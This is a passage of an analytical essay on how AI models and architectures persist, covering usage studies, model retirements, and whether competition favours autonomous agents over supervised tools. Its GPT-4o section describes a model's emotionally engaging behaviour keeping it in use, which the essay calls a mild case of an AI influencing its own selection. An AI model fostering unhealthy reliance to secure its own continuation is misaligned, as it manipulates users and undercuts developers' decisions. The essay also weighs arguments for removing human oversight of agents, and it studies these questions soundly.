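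Being able to reuse existing weights is another reason for developers to stay close to their current architecture. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model of 250 billion weights with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. It can therefore handle a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation that full attention would need. Its developers wanted to reuse weights from their previous model, but because the architecture had changed, they could reuse only enough to supply about 2.3% of the new model and had to train the rest from scratch.

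Smaller changes preserve much more of the earlier training. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by converting 24 layers of Kimi K3 and training the model further. Developers can also convert a transformer into a largely recurrent model. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported in 2024 that the developers of RWKV, a recurrent design, had modified a 32-billion-weight transformer to use their linear-attention layers. Conversion saves most of the cost of training, though MiniMax's experience with sliding windows suggests that the result can be worse than a model built that way from the start. A developer with a good transformer therefore has a reason to change it a few layers at a time, even if an entirely new design would be better in the long run.

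### Spiro's comparison with biological evolution

Telling whether architectures succeed through their merits or by chance requires a longer record than one year of releases. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) uses such a record, compiling 935 ablation experiments from 161 papers. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component of a network and measure how performance changes. Among the 568 major ablations, which removed a component completely, 68% made the network worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it.

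Spiro compares these figures with the effects of mutations in eight organisms, from viruses to humans. Only 1% to 6% of those mutations are beneficial, but the distributions have a similar shape, with many small effects and a few very large ones. Spiro concludes that the statistics of evolution depend on which designs are possible and how well they work, not on whether blind mutation or an engineer searches among them. The higher share of beneficial changes would then measure the advantage of searching on purpose.

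The finding that 13% of removals improve a network is doubtful. Spiro collected 140 of the experiments by hand and had a language model extract the other 795 from papers. None of the hand-collected changes was beneficial, compared with 15.3% of the machine-extracted ones. Spiro attributes this to the hand-collected set containing only removals, while the other set also includes substitutions that can help. If the 13% figure is right, many published designs contain parts that they would be better without, and such parts may have spread only because they accompanied something useful.

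That can't be the whole explanation, because the 13% figure also covers only removals. It implies about 74 beneficial removals, all among the 428 that the language model extracted, which is a rate of about 17%. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 140 would be far below one in a billion. Either the two sets of papers differ greatly or the extraction introduced errors. One possible error is a wrong sign. The study's formula counts any increase in a score as an improvement, which is wrong for measures such as error rates unless their signs are reversed first. The study's description of its method doesn't mention reversing them.

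Ablations also cover the wrong designs for a study of survival, because researchers usually publish them for networks that worked, often to show that each part was necessary. They rarely publish designs that failed. On the biological side, measurements of individual mutations were available for only two of the eight organisms. For the others, including the fruit fly, which was the closest match in shape, Spiro generated artificial data from published summaries. The study is a preprint by an independent researcher and has not yet been peer reviewed.

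Spiro also lists 125 named architectures introduced from 2012 to 2024 and fits their running total to an S-shaped curve that levels off near 142. Taken literally, this leaves room for only 17 more. The fit is extremely close, but a close fit is easy to achieve because a running total can only rise. The ceiling also depends on what counts as a new architecture. Kimi Delta Attention, for example, would be one of the 17 only if it counts as new rather than as a variant of an older method.

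The same problem affects Spiro's claim that recurrent networks produced their last new variant in 2015 and then declined, like animals in a mass extinction. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* traces three much later designs, RWKV, xLSTM and Griffin, to the recurrent tradition. Mamba also works like a recurrent network, carrying a fixed-size summary from token to token, and Spiro's data include 38 ablations of Mamba and related designs under a different heading. Latent Space reported that a version of RWKV had reached 1.5 billion Windows computers by the end of 2024, although a copy that comes with an operating system may get little use. Recurrent networks lost their leading position to transformers, but the method survived and now handles much of the processing in hybrids.

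The study lists 14 features that different groups invented three or more times, which is its most useful evidence for judging the role of chance. Attention, for example, has five separate origins, or four if we count only groups that share no authors and work in different fields. Repeated invention suggests that a feature solves a common problem, much as Conway Morris argued from convergence against Gould. But AI researchers read each other's papers, and Spiro accepts that the counts are upper limits. The designs of 2026 allow a similar inference with the same weakness. Several companies found different ways to make attention use fewer computing resources, so there was probably real pressure to do so, even if chance influenced which method each chose.

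### The Frankle–Rush wager

The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet on whether the transformer will keep its lead. Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing.

Rush took his side because he was interested in S4, an early state-space model, and optimistic that a small laboratory could invent something radically different. But in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022) he already said he expected to lose. He argued that companies plan very large models years ahead and will not risk major changes. He also argued, much as Hooker does, that hardware built for the transformer would entrench it. Rush was too pessimistic about major changes, since Moonshot made one in the largest open-weight model of its time. He may still lose, because the new models still use some attention.

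The bet's terms don't settle whether a hybrid counts as "Transformer-like". A participant in *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money Manifold prediction market on the bet, reports that Rush said mixtures of experts count as transformers if the experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids, but the market's page records no ruling. In the interview, Rush was also unsure whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count.

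Forecasters favour Frankle by different margins. The Manifold market gave him a 64% chance in April 2026. A separate question, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), stood at 98% in November 2025, with only 19 forecasters. Uncertainty about hybrids could explain part of the gap. Both forecasts predate Kimi K3.

The bet was still open in late November 2026. If any use of attention makes a model "Transformer-like", all 31 recent designs in Raschka's gallery qualify. Kimi K3 might not qualify under a stricter definition, but its developer, Moonshot, says it performs worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose architectures are not public. To win, Rush would probably need evidence that the leading closed models have largely abandoned attention, and only their developers could provide it.

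## Which models keep their users and descendants?

Individual models do not lead for long, whatever their architecture. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026 on its capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The median leader held first place for about seven weeks. If buyers always switched immediately to the highest-scoring model, the most-used model would change about as often.

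A model's use can lag behind its scores even without lock-in, because news of a better model takes time to spread. Suppose a model takes the top score when it has 10% of use and a monthly growth factor 1.3 times its rivals'. By the replicator rule, it would still have less than 15% of use when another model outscored it seven weeks later. Better evidence of lock-in comes from following customers for several months and from what they do when a developer withdraws their model.

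### Models change faster than companies

The largest public studies of model use rely on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, focusing on the year to November 2025. The data included the model, time and cost of each request, but not its text. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used a longer record of 380 trillion tokens, from January 2024 to April 2026, mainly to study share prices.

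Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens. Many of its customers are developers, who probably switch models more readily than most people. Aubakirova and colleagues also have a stake in the subject. Some work for OpenRouter, which benefits when customers want access to many models, and the others work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

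Borri and colleagues checked how many of the top ten models and developers were still in the top ten twelve weeks later:

| Ranked by | Models still in the top ten | Developers still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80% | 90% |
| Tokens | 35% | 85% |
| Money spent | 35% | 80% |

These figures are rough because the last 90 days of the data contain only one or two pairs of weeks that far apart. Over four weeks, where there are more pairs to compare, 58% of the top models by tokens kept their place, as did 78% of the developers. A company can therefore stay near the top while its customers switch from one of its models to the next.

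The group of models that handle the most requests changes much less than the group that process the most tokens. This may be because established software keeps sending many short requests to the same model, while customers with long tasks move to new models sooner, but nobody has tested this explanation. Most applications seem to stick to one model. The average account had used more than five models over the whole period, but only 36% of applications used two or more in the latest month.

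### Tokens and money

Open-weight models handled 48.4% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 13 April 2026, according to Borri and colleagues' data. That was up from about a third in late 2025, when Aubakirova and colleagues thought the share had settled at roughly 30%. Borri and colleagues also attribute an estimate of about 48% to Demirer and colleagues, who collected figures from OpenRouter's public website. But open-weight models earned only 15.3% of the money, because customers paid about five times as much per token for closed models.

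Over half of the use of open-weight models in Aubakirova and colleagues' data was role-play and storytelling, where a bad answer does little harm. This fits the idea that buyers with different needs keep different models in use.

Tokens and money also give opposite answers on whether the market is becoming more concentrated. Borri and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. Ten equal competitors would give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and two would give 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives the number of equal competitors that would produce the same concentration:

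| | January 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by tokens | 9.5 | 30.0 |
| Models, by money | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Developers, by tokens | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Developers, by money | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Tokens on OpenRouter are now spread over three times as many models as in January 2024, while spending has become as concentrated as if three companies shared it equally. The January 2024 values are less reliable because OpenRouter was tiny then. Still, companies could be dropping out of the group that earns most of the money even as the number of models in use grows. Many of the models that people still use may earn too little to pay for a successor.

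Old models can also stay in use after better versions appear. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests for open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 on AI Ping, a service their own company runs. Of the 16 groups of models they compared, the top five received 87.4% of requests. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together came first with 32.0%, ahead of the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 with about 25%. Qwen2.5-72B also remained in use after later Qwen releases.

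Li and colleagues suggest that companies keep a version because they have already tested it and adjusted their prompts to it. They caution that they can't tell from one quarter's figures how quickly old versions lose users, and that their sample does not represent the world market. In their data, wide availability did not guarantee heavy use. A fair number of companies hosted QwQ-32B, another older model, but it received little traffic.

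### Does a lower price win users?

Aubakirova and colleagues compared models' prices with their use and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the most-used models at about $1.94 per million tokens, while IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro cost less than 4 cents per million tokens and was used several thousand times less.

The flat line between price and usage is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that demand responds little to price. Better models usually cost more but also attract more users, which can hide the effect of price. Claude Sonnet 4 might have lost many customers if Anthropic had doubled its price and changed nothing else.

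Borri and colleagues compared prices of the same open-weight model across dates and hosting companies. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.2% more token use. But when they accounted for each host's usual traffic and the model's popularity on the day, the association disappeared. Cheaper hosts may therefore attract more traffic for some reason other than price. Neither result shows whether a cheaper model takes users from an expensive one. To find out, researchers would need to study price cuts on models that did not otherwise change and see where the new users came from.

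### Early users who stay

Most people who try a model on OpenRouter soon stop using it. Borri and colleagues followed 18.4 million cases in which an account used a model for the first time. In the twelfth week, 5.4% of those who had tried a closed model were still using it, compared with 4.8% of those who had tried an open-weight model. Retention was somewhat higher for developers than for individual models. Among five leading developers, between 6.4% (Meta) and 12.8% (Anthropic) of new accounts were using one of the company's models in the twelfth week.

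Aubakirova and colleagues found exceptions among early adopters. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. People who started later left faster. With GPT-4o mini, only the group from its launch month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers.

The researchers call this the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. In their account, some customers have a job that no existing model can do, and they try each new model until one can do it. They then build their software around that model and have little reason to switch, even when a rival becomes as good. Customers who arrive later can choose among several models that can do the job, so they aren't tied to any one of them.

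This lock-in resembles the effect of a company's own prompts more than Arthur's model, because it keeps early users without attracting new ones.

A simpler explanation is that early users may stay longer because they are a different kind of person. Borri and colleagues found that 6.9% of experienced users were still using a newly adopted model in the twelfth week, compared with 4.4% of other users. If experienced developers make up a larger share of users at launch, the first group will keep using the model longer even if it suits them no better than it suits later users. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare early and late adopters with the same experience and kind of work. They would also need a longer record, because the data ended in November 2025, when hardly any of the later groups for Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached their fifth month.

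A model can be heavily used without a loyal early group. Gemini 2.0 Flash never had one, yet it was among the most-used models on the platform. A model that gains 100,000 users a month and keeps them for two months on average has 200,000 users at any time, the same as one that gains 20,000 a month and keeps them for ten. But the first model depends more on new users, and its use will fall quickly once new users prefer something else.

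Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think they had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work. If so, they returned because of the models' merits, not because leaving was difficult.

### When a developer withdraws a model

The owner of a closed model can end its use on a fixed date, whether or not customers are ready. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for code changes that moved applications off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of the 22,555 changes found, 5,139 matched an official retirement and 3,933 concerned a model that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62% were real migrations, so Kim adjusted the main estimates accordingly.

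Programmers made an estimated 82% of these migrations after the shutdown, with a 95% interval from 79% to 84%. Without the adjustment, the median change came 39 days after the shutdown.

A late migration did not always mean that the application had broken. Among the late migrations in the checked sample, 40% were repairs to a working product, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and most of the rest removed old names from lists of models. Some of the applications were probably no longer in use. Failures could also go unnoticed. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, and the application had hidden the error in about 8% of real migrations.

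Kim could count only applications that somebody eventually changed. This leaves out applications that broke and stayed broken, so the share of all affected applications that moved in time may be below 18%. But some programmers may have stopped using a model early and tidied up the code later. Kim would count them as late, so the share could also be above 18%.

Longer notice seems to help users migrate on time. Doubling the notice was associated with roughly 60% to 65% lower odds of a late migration. But this result may depend heavily on one case, OpenAI's Assistants API. It had a year's notice, and only about one migration in seven was late. Because it was a whole interface, leaving it meant rewriting code, so programmers may have planned further ahead. For models that OpenAI retired with about six to eight months' notice, between 59% and 97% of migrations were late before adjustment. For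 Anthropic's models, which had two to four months' notice, the range was 79% to 98%.

The cost in code was usually small:

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tool use | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

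Fine-tuned applications were the hardest to move to a new model because the customer's extra training was lost with the old one. For other applications, most of the work should be checking that the new model performs as well as the old one, but few programmers seem to have done much checking. Only 8% of the matched changes involved prompts, and 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned a set of tests.

Competitors gained few customers from these retirements. Of the migrations that named a new model, about 70% stayed with the developer that had withdrawn the old one, 16% added another company's model alongside that developer's, and only 8% switched to another company entirely. Customers whose application had broken were no more likely to leave than others.

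The retired model lost all its users, but its developer kept most of them. Having to change six lines of code is too small an obstacle to explain why they stayed. Most probably took the successor that the developer recommended because it was the easiest choice and good enough. This evidence comes from public projects on GitHub, and a large company with a big bill may compare suppliers more carefully.

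### GPT-4o and its users

Some ChatGPT users objected to OpenAI replacing a model even though they had no code to change. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it after users protested. It then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

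*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with the help of another OpenAI model. Users valued what they had developed through long use of the model, including a sense of relationship, and many found its replacement inadequate. A smaller study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts (27%). Only 93 posts combined attachment with practical dependence. Some users complained of losing a tool their business relied on, and one did not care whether the new model was smarter.

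Posts under a protest hashtag show that a model with a better score isn't better for every user. They come from people who objected, though, so we can't use them to estimate how many ChatGPT users wanted the old model. OpenAI acknowledged that some users needed more time to switch and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months.

GPT-4o's behaviour therefore helped to keep it in use, though there is no sign that the model aimed at this. This is a mild example of an AI system influencing its own selection. But OpenAI saw part of the model's appeal as a fault, and listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. It eventually acted on that judgement despite users' attachment to GPT-4o. If OpenAI had published the weights, the protesters could have paid another company to keep running the model.

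It's also hard to say exactly what survived during those six months. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Wu also notes that programmers lost access to the version used in ChatGPT four days after ChatGPT retired it, though they could still use an older version from November 2024.

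### Families on Hugging Face

Users keep a model running, but it has descendants only if developers build on it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces which models were built on which others among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The most downloaded model was an explicit-image detector, but the model with the most direct descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

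Reproduction is very uneven even within a family. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, but only two of them had descendants of their own. Those two lines brought the family to 147 models over five generations. The longest lines on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves. The replicator rule predicts this shape for a form's share, but these curves show the running total of models in each family. The total levels off when developers stop building on a family, perhaps because they have moved to its successor. Laufer and colleagues count each separately released base model as the start of a new family, so a company's new version can start one family and end the growth of the old one.

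Laufer and colleagues then compared the models' metadata, which records each model's licence, languages and task. Members of a family were more alike than random pairs. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If changes were random, the siblings would resemble each other less than they resembled the parent, because they would differ wherever either had changed.

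A simple calculation shows what the finding requires. Let q be the probability that a child changes a particular trait, and suppose that every change is to the same new value. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − q, and two siblings match with probability

(1 − q)² + q²

Siblings match each other more often than they match their parent only if q, the chance that a child makes the change, is above one half. If 20% of children make the change, siblings match 68% of the time and a parent and child 80%. If 90% make it, siblings match 82% of the time and a parent and child only 10%. For siblings to be more alike overall, there must be some traits that most children change in the same way.

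Laufer and colleagues suggest that the models are responding to pressures from their environment. But some of the similarity between siblings may come from labelling. Hugging Face gives a fine-tuned model a tag that names its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks. The same pattern appeared in the longer documentation pages, but software often generates those from a template.

### Selection or developers' habits

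The researchers found that derived models differed from their parents in three ways. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, mostly from a restrictive one, such as those for Google's Gemma models, to a more open one, sometimes against the parent's terms. Parents that listed many languages often had children that listed only a few, usually including English. The children's documentation was about half as long, and software had written at least part of the page for about 30% of derived models.

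None of these shifts is evidence of selection by itself, because a trait can spread without selection if developers change it in a model's descendants. Selection requires models with the trait to have more descendants. Imagine 100 models, half with a permissive licence and half with a restrictive one. If every model has two children, and developers give a fifth of the restrictive models' children a permissive licence, 60% of the children have a permissive licence. The share is the same if children always keep their parent's licence, but permissive models have three children each and restrictive ones have two.

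| | Permissive children | Restrictive children | Permissive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers change some licences | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Permissive models have more children | 150 | 100 | 60% |

The share of models with permissive licences could rise from 50% to 60% because some descendants switch to permissive licences, or because permissively licensed models have more descendants. Only the second would be selection. Laufer and colleagues measured changes in licence between parent and child. To find selection, researchers would have to compare the number of descendants of similar models with different licences.

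The shift in documentation is the clearest case of habit, since fine-tuning software generates the page and the developer leaves it unchanged. The shift in languages may partly reflect labelling. A developer who trains a model further on English text may list only English, even if the model can still answer in French.

The role of selection in licence choice is harder to judge. Laufer and colleagues think a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Developers who choose open licences because they expect more people to use their models are anticipating selection, but selection plays no part if they choose a licence out of habit.

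Quantised copies, which store a model's weights in less detail to save memory, provide better evidence of selection. Developers are far less likely to build on them than on fine-tuned models, a difference that Laufer and colleagues mention only to explain why they left some models out of their family comparisons. The reduced detail itself probably causes this difference, because it makes the weights harder to train further. By Godfrey-Smith's test, that is selection for being easy to build on. Quantised copies are still common because developers keep making new ones from the originals.

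## Does competition favour autonomous agents over bounded tools?

Developers can deploy the same model as a bounded tool or as an agent. A bounded tool performs a defined task on request and leaves further action to people, while an agent takes many steps toward a goal with little human intervention. Companies have expanded their use of agents since late 2024, but mostly alongside simpler tools and under human supervision. People disagree about whether competition will eventually lead companies to remove that supervision.

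Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of "tool AI", used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would choose the route and then drive the car.

### Why agents might win

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. One reason is speed. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slowest step in a process limits how much anyone can gain by speeding up the others. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and the AI's part becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

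1 / [h + (1 − h)/k]

If a human accounts for a fraction h of the time a task takes, a faster AI can speed up the whole task by a factor of at most 1/h. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, a human overseer who accounts for half the time of each decision would prevent the system from ever running more than twice as fast. The share of time saved by removing the person also grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the AI and one for the person who checks it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a later AI does its part in one hour, removing the person saves half.

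People may also become poor at checking AI output. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Gwern also argues that being able to choose actions makes a system more intelligent. A system that can decide which examples to study, how long to compute and when to look something up can learn more from the same data. An agent can also act as a tool by limiting itself to advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern adds that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

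This second argument is more about how developers train models than what they sell. A model can choose its own training examples without having permission to spend a customer's money. Some buyers may also want a guarantee that a system can't act, and an agent that refrains from acting doesn't provide one.

Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or stop the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Slow adoption alone therefore wouldn't refute his argument.

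### Why bounded tools might last

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes that even extremely capable AI could consist of many services that each perform a task. Some of these services would develop new ones, so progress would not depend on building a single general agent. His example of a safe service is translation, which may benefit from broad knowledge of the world but is still a narrow task. Drexler also argues that developers can train agents in human-like environments and use the resulting skills in bounded services. If so, Gwern could be wrong about what companies will deploy even if he is right about learning.

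Drexler expects that asking people for advice will often be economical, and that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. An engineering firm might have AI run thousands of calculations for a bridge, but it chooses the final design only once. Having people spend a day on that choice would add little time to a project that takes years.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect reliability, legal liability and regulation to favour systems that people can control. A system may be capable of a task but not reliable enough to be left unsupervised. To illustrate the difference, Narayanan points out in a set of slides that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique which argues that the essay understates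 AI's impact, still accepts the gap between capability and reliability, and that adoption is slow where safety is critical.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a company can control an AI system without having a person approve every step. For example, it can audit the system, monitor it, install automatic cut-offs or give it only the permissions it needs. They expect monitoring AI to become a new kind of human work, according to Fast Feed's *Here’s why we need to start thinking of AI as “normal”*.

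### When a human check pays

Much of the disagreement comes down to what a check costs and what an unchecked error costs. Let v be the cost of a person's time to check one action and d the cost of the delay. Let e be the probability that the action is harmful, r the share of harmful actions that the person catches and L the loss from each one that goes through. The check pays for itself if

v + d < e × r × L

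The numbers in this table are invented, with a person who catches 80% of errors:

| Action | Checking and delay | Error rate | Loss per error | Loss the check prevents, on average | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email | $2 | 1% | $50 | $0.40 | No |
| Supplier payment | $2 | 1% | $5,000 | $40 | Yes |
| Supplier payment, better agent | $2 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $4 | Yes |
| Trade in a fast market | $102 | 1% | $5,000 | $40 | No |

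Gwern's trading example resembles the last row, where delay accounts for nearly all of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the payments. As agents become more reliable, fewer kinds of action are worth checking. But companies may then trust agents with actions where errors do more damage, so supervision could shift to those actions instead of disappearing.

An agent is harder to leave unchecked on long tasks because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never notices its own mistakes, it completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37%. A person who checks after every ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds much on it.

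People also disagree about whether a collection of bounded services becomes an agent in practice. Suppose one service reads a company's invoices, another decides which to pay and a third makes the payments. If software passes the results along without a person's approval, the company has an agent that pays bills, even though each part is a bounded tool. Drexler acknowledges that the conditions for avoiding such agent-like behaviour need further study. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that the methods used to build safe AI could probably produce dangerous agents too.

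Conversely, a capable agent can behave much like a tool when a company puts it into a fixed sequence of steps. Classifying a system requires looking at the whole deployment and at which actions need a person's consent.

### How companies run agents

The most detailed evidence on working agents comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, focusing on 86 systems in use or in a pilot phase, and interviewed 20 teams.

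Of the 60 systems with reported step counts, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the output in 74% of systems, though only 31 respondents answered that question. Another AI model judged the output in 52%, usually in addition to human checks. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had their agents follow a workflow people had laid out in advance. One medical agent, for example, always looks up the patient's insurance coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment.

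Speed mattered less than Gwern's trading example suggests. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. Some teams ran their agents overnight. The teams said an agent that takes minutes can still be ten times faster than the people who did the work before, so a short human check would lose little of the time saved.

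Of the builders who had compared an agent with ordinary software or human labour for the same purpose, 83% favoured the agent. This is weak evidence that agents are better, because the survey went to people who had chosen to build them, and many were recruited through the researchers' own networks and events about agents.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up some capability to keep their agents reliable. But their sample leaves out systems that companies had already abandoned, so it can't show whether unsupervised agents failed more often, which would be selection for supervision, or whether teams were cautious and never tried them.

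### How supervision changes with experience

Supervision also changes as people get used to an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to step in when something goes wrong instead of approving actions in advance.

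Anthropic attributes the trend to growing trust, but it could also arise if cautious users quit early, leaving mostly people who were willing to trust the product from the start. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to rule this out.

The interruptions suggest that people still contribute something, unlike the human players in the later years of advanced chess. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it.

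Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile for how long agents worked independently in a single turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical. Claude itself made these classifications, and they don't show how carefully people reviewed what they approved.

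Agents are also getting access to more powerful tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 tools that developers had published in the MCP format between November 2024 and February 2026. He distinguished "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance, from tools for reading data and for reasoning. Over that period, action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65%. By the replicator rule, their use grew about 11% a month faster than use of the other tools. Most of the shift came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

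These tools blur the boundary that Drexler relies on, since a service that can operate a computer is hard to confine to one task. But Stein distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure it. An agent may be able to send money and still need approval for every payment. His usage figures come from downloads of a subset of the tools, so they don't show how often agents used the tools.

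### More code than finished software

Software development offers a direct comparison between bounded tools and agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. The researchers matched each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less common.

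| Tools adopted | Increase in commits (recorded sets of code changes) |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | 140% |
| All three | 180% |

Most of the gain in commits came from interactive agents, which multiplied them by about 1.7 on top of autocomplete. Autonomous agents multiplied them by a further 1.2, but they are newer, so developers may not yet have learned to use them fully. Developers also adopted the newer tools alongside the older ones, which is evidence that agents supplement tools more than they replace them.

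With all three kinds of tool, commits rose by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other.

A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it. If both start at 1 and matter equally, the output is

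(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code with the same human effort raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. This limit, which is close to Amdahl's law, makes agents less valuable for now, but it also increases the reward for automating the review, which is the pressure Gwern describes.

More software doesn't necessarily mean more use, either. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not. Many of the additional apps have hardly any users.

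### Large companies and earnings

Agents have spread furthest in large companies. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Chatbots were still more common. Of all respondents, 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the business, and about 20% said the same of agents.

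Thirty-seven percent of respondents said AI had affected their organisation's earnings, about the same as the 39% that IT Brief UK gives for the previous year. These figures give no sign that the spread of agents has brought financial gains to more companies. But they don't show that agents have failed to pay off, because the question covered every kind of AI and asked only whether there was an effect. An organisation whose benefit had doubled would give the same answer as before.

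Agents may be displacing one kind of bounded tool, the software that companies buy. In the survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. What they build instead is presumably often ordinary software too, so the agent replaces the tool's seller rather than the tool.

The 6% of respondents who reported the largest benefits from AI were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business. They were also more likely to have rules for when a person must check a model's output. Tinkoff and colleagues had only 92 such respondents, and successful companies may have more money to spend on both agents and checks. Still, the companies that benefit most don't seem to have abandoned supervision.

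### What would settle the dispute

The evidence as a whole is consistent with agents that supplement existing tools and survive under human supervision. Gwern contrasts tools that only advise with agents that act alone, which leaves little room for supervised agents. Narayanan and Kapoor came closer because they expected people to keep control by monitoring as well as by approving each step. Gwern may still be right about the trend towards autonomy, since experienced users approve fewer actions in advance.

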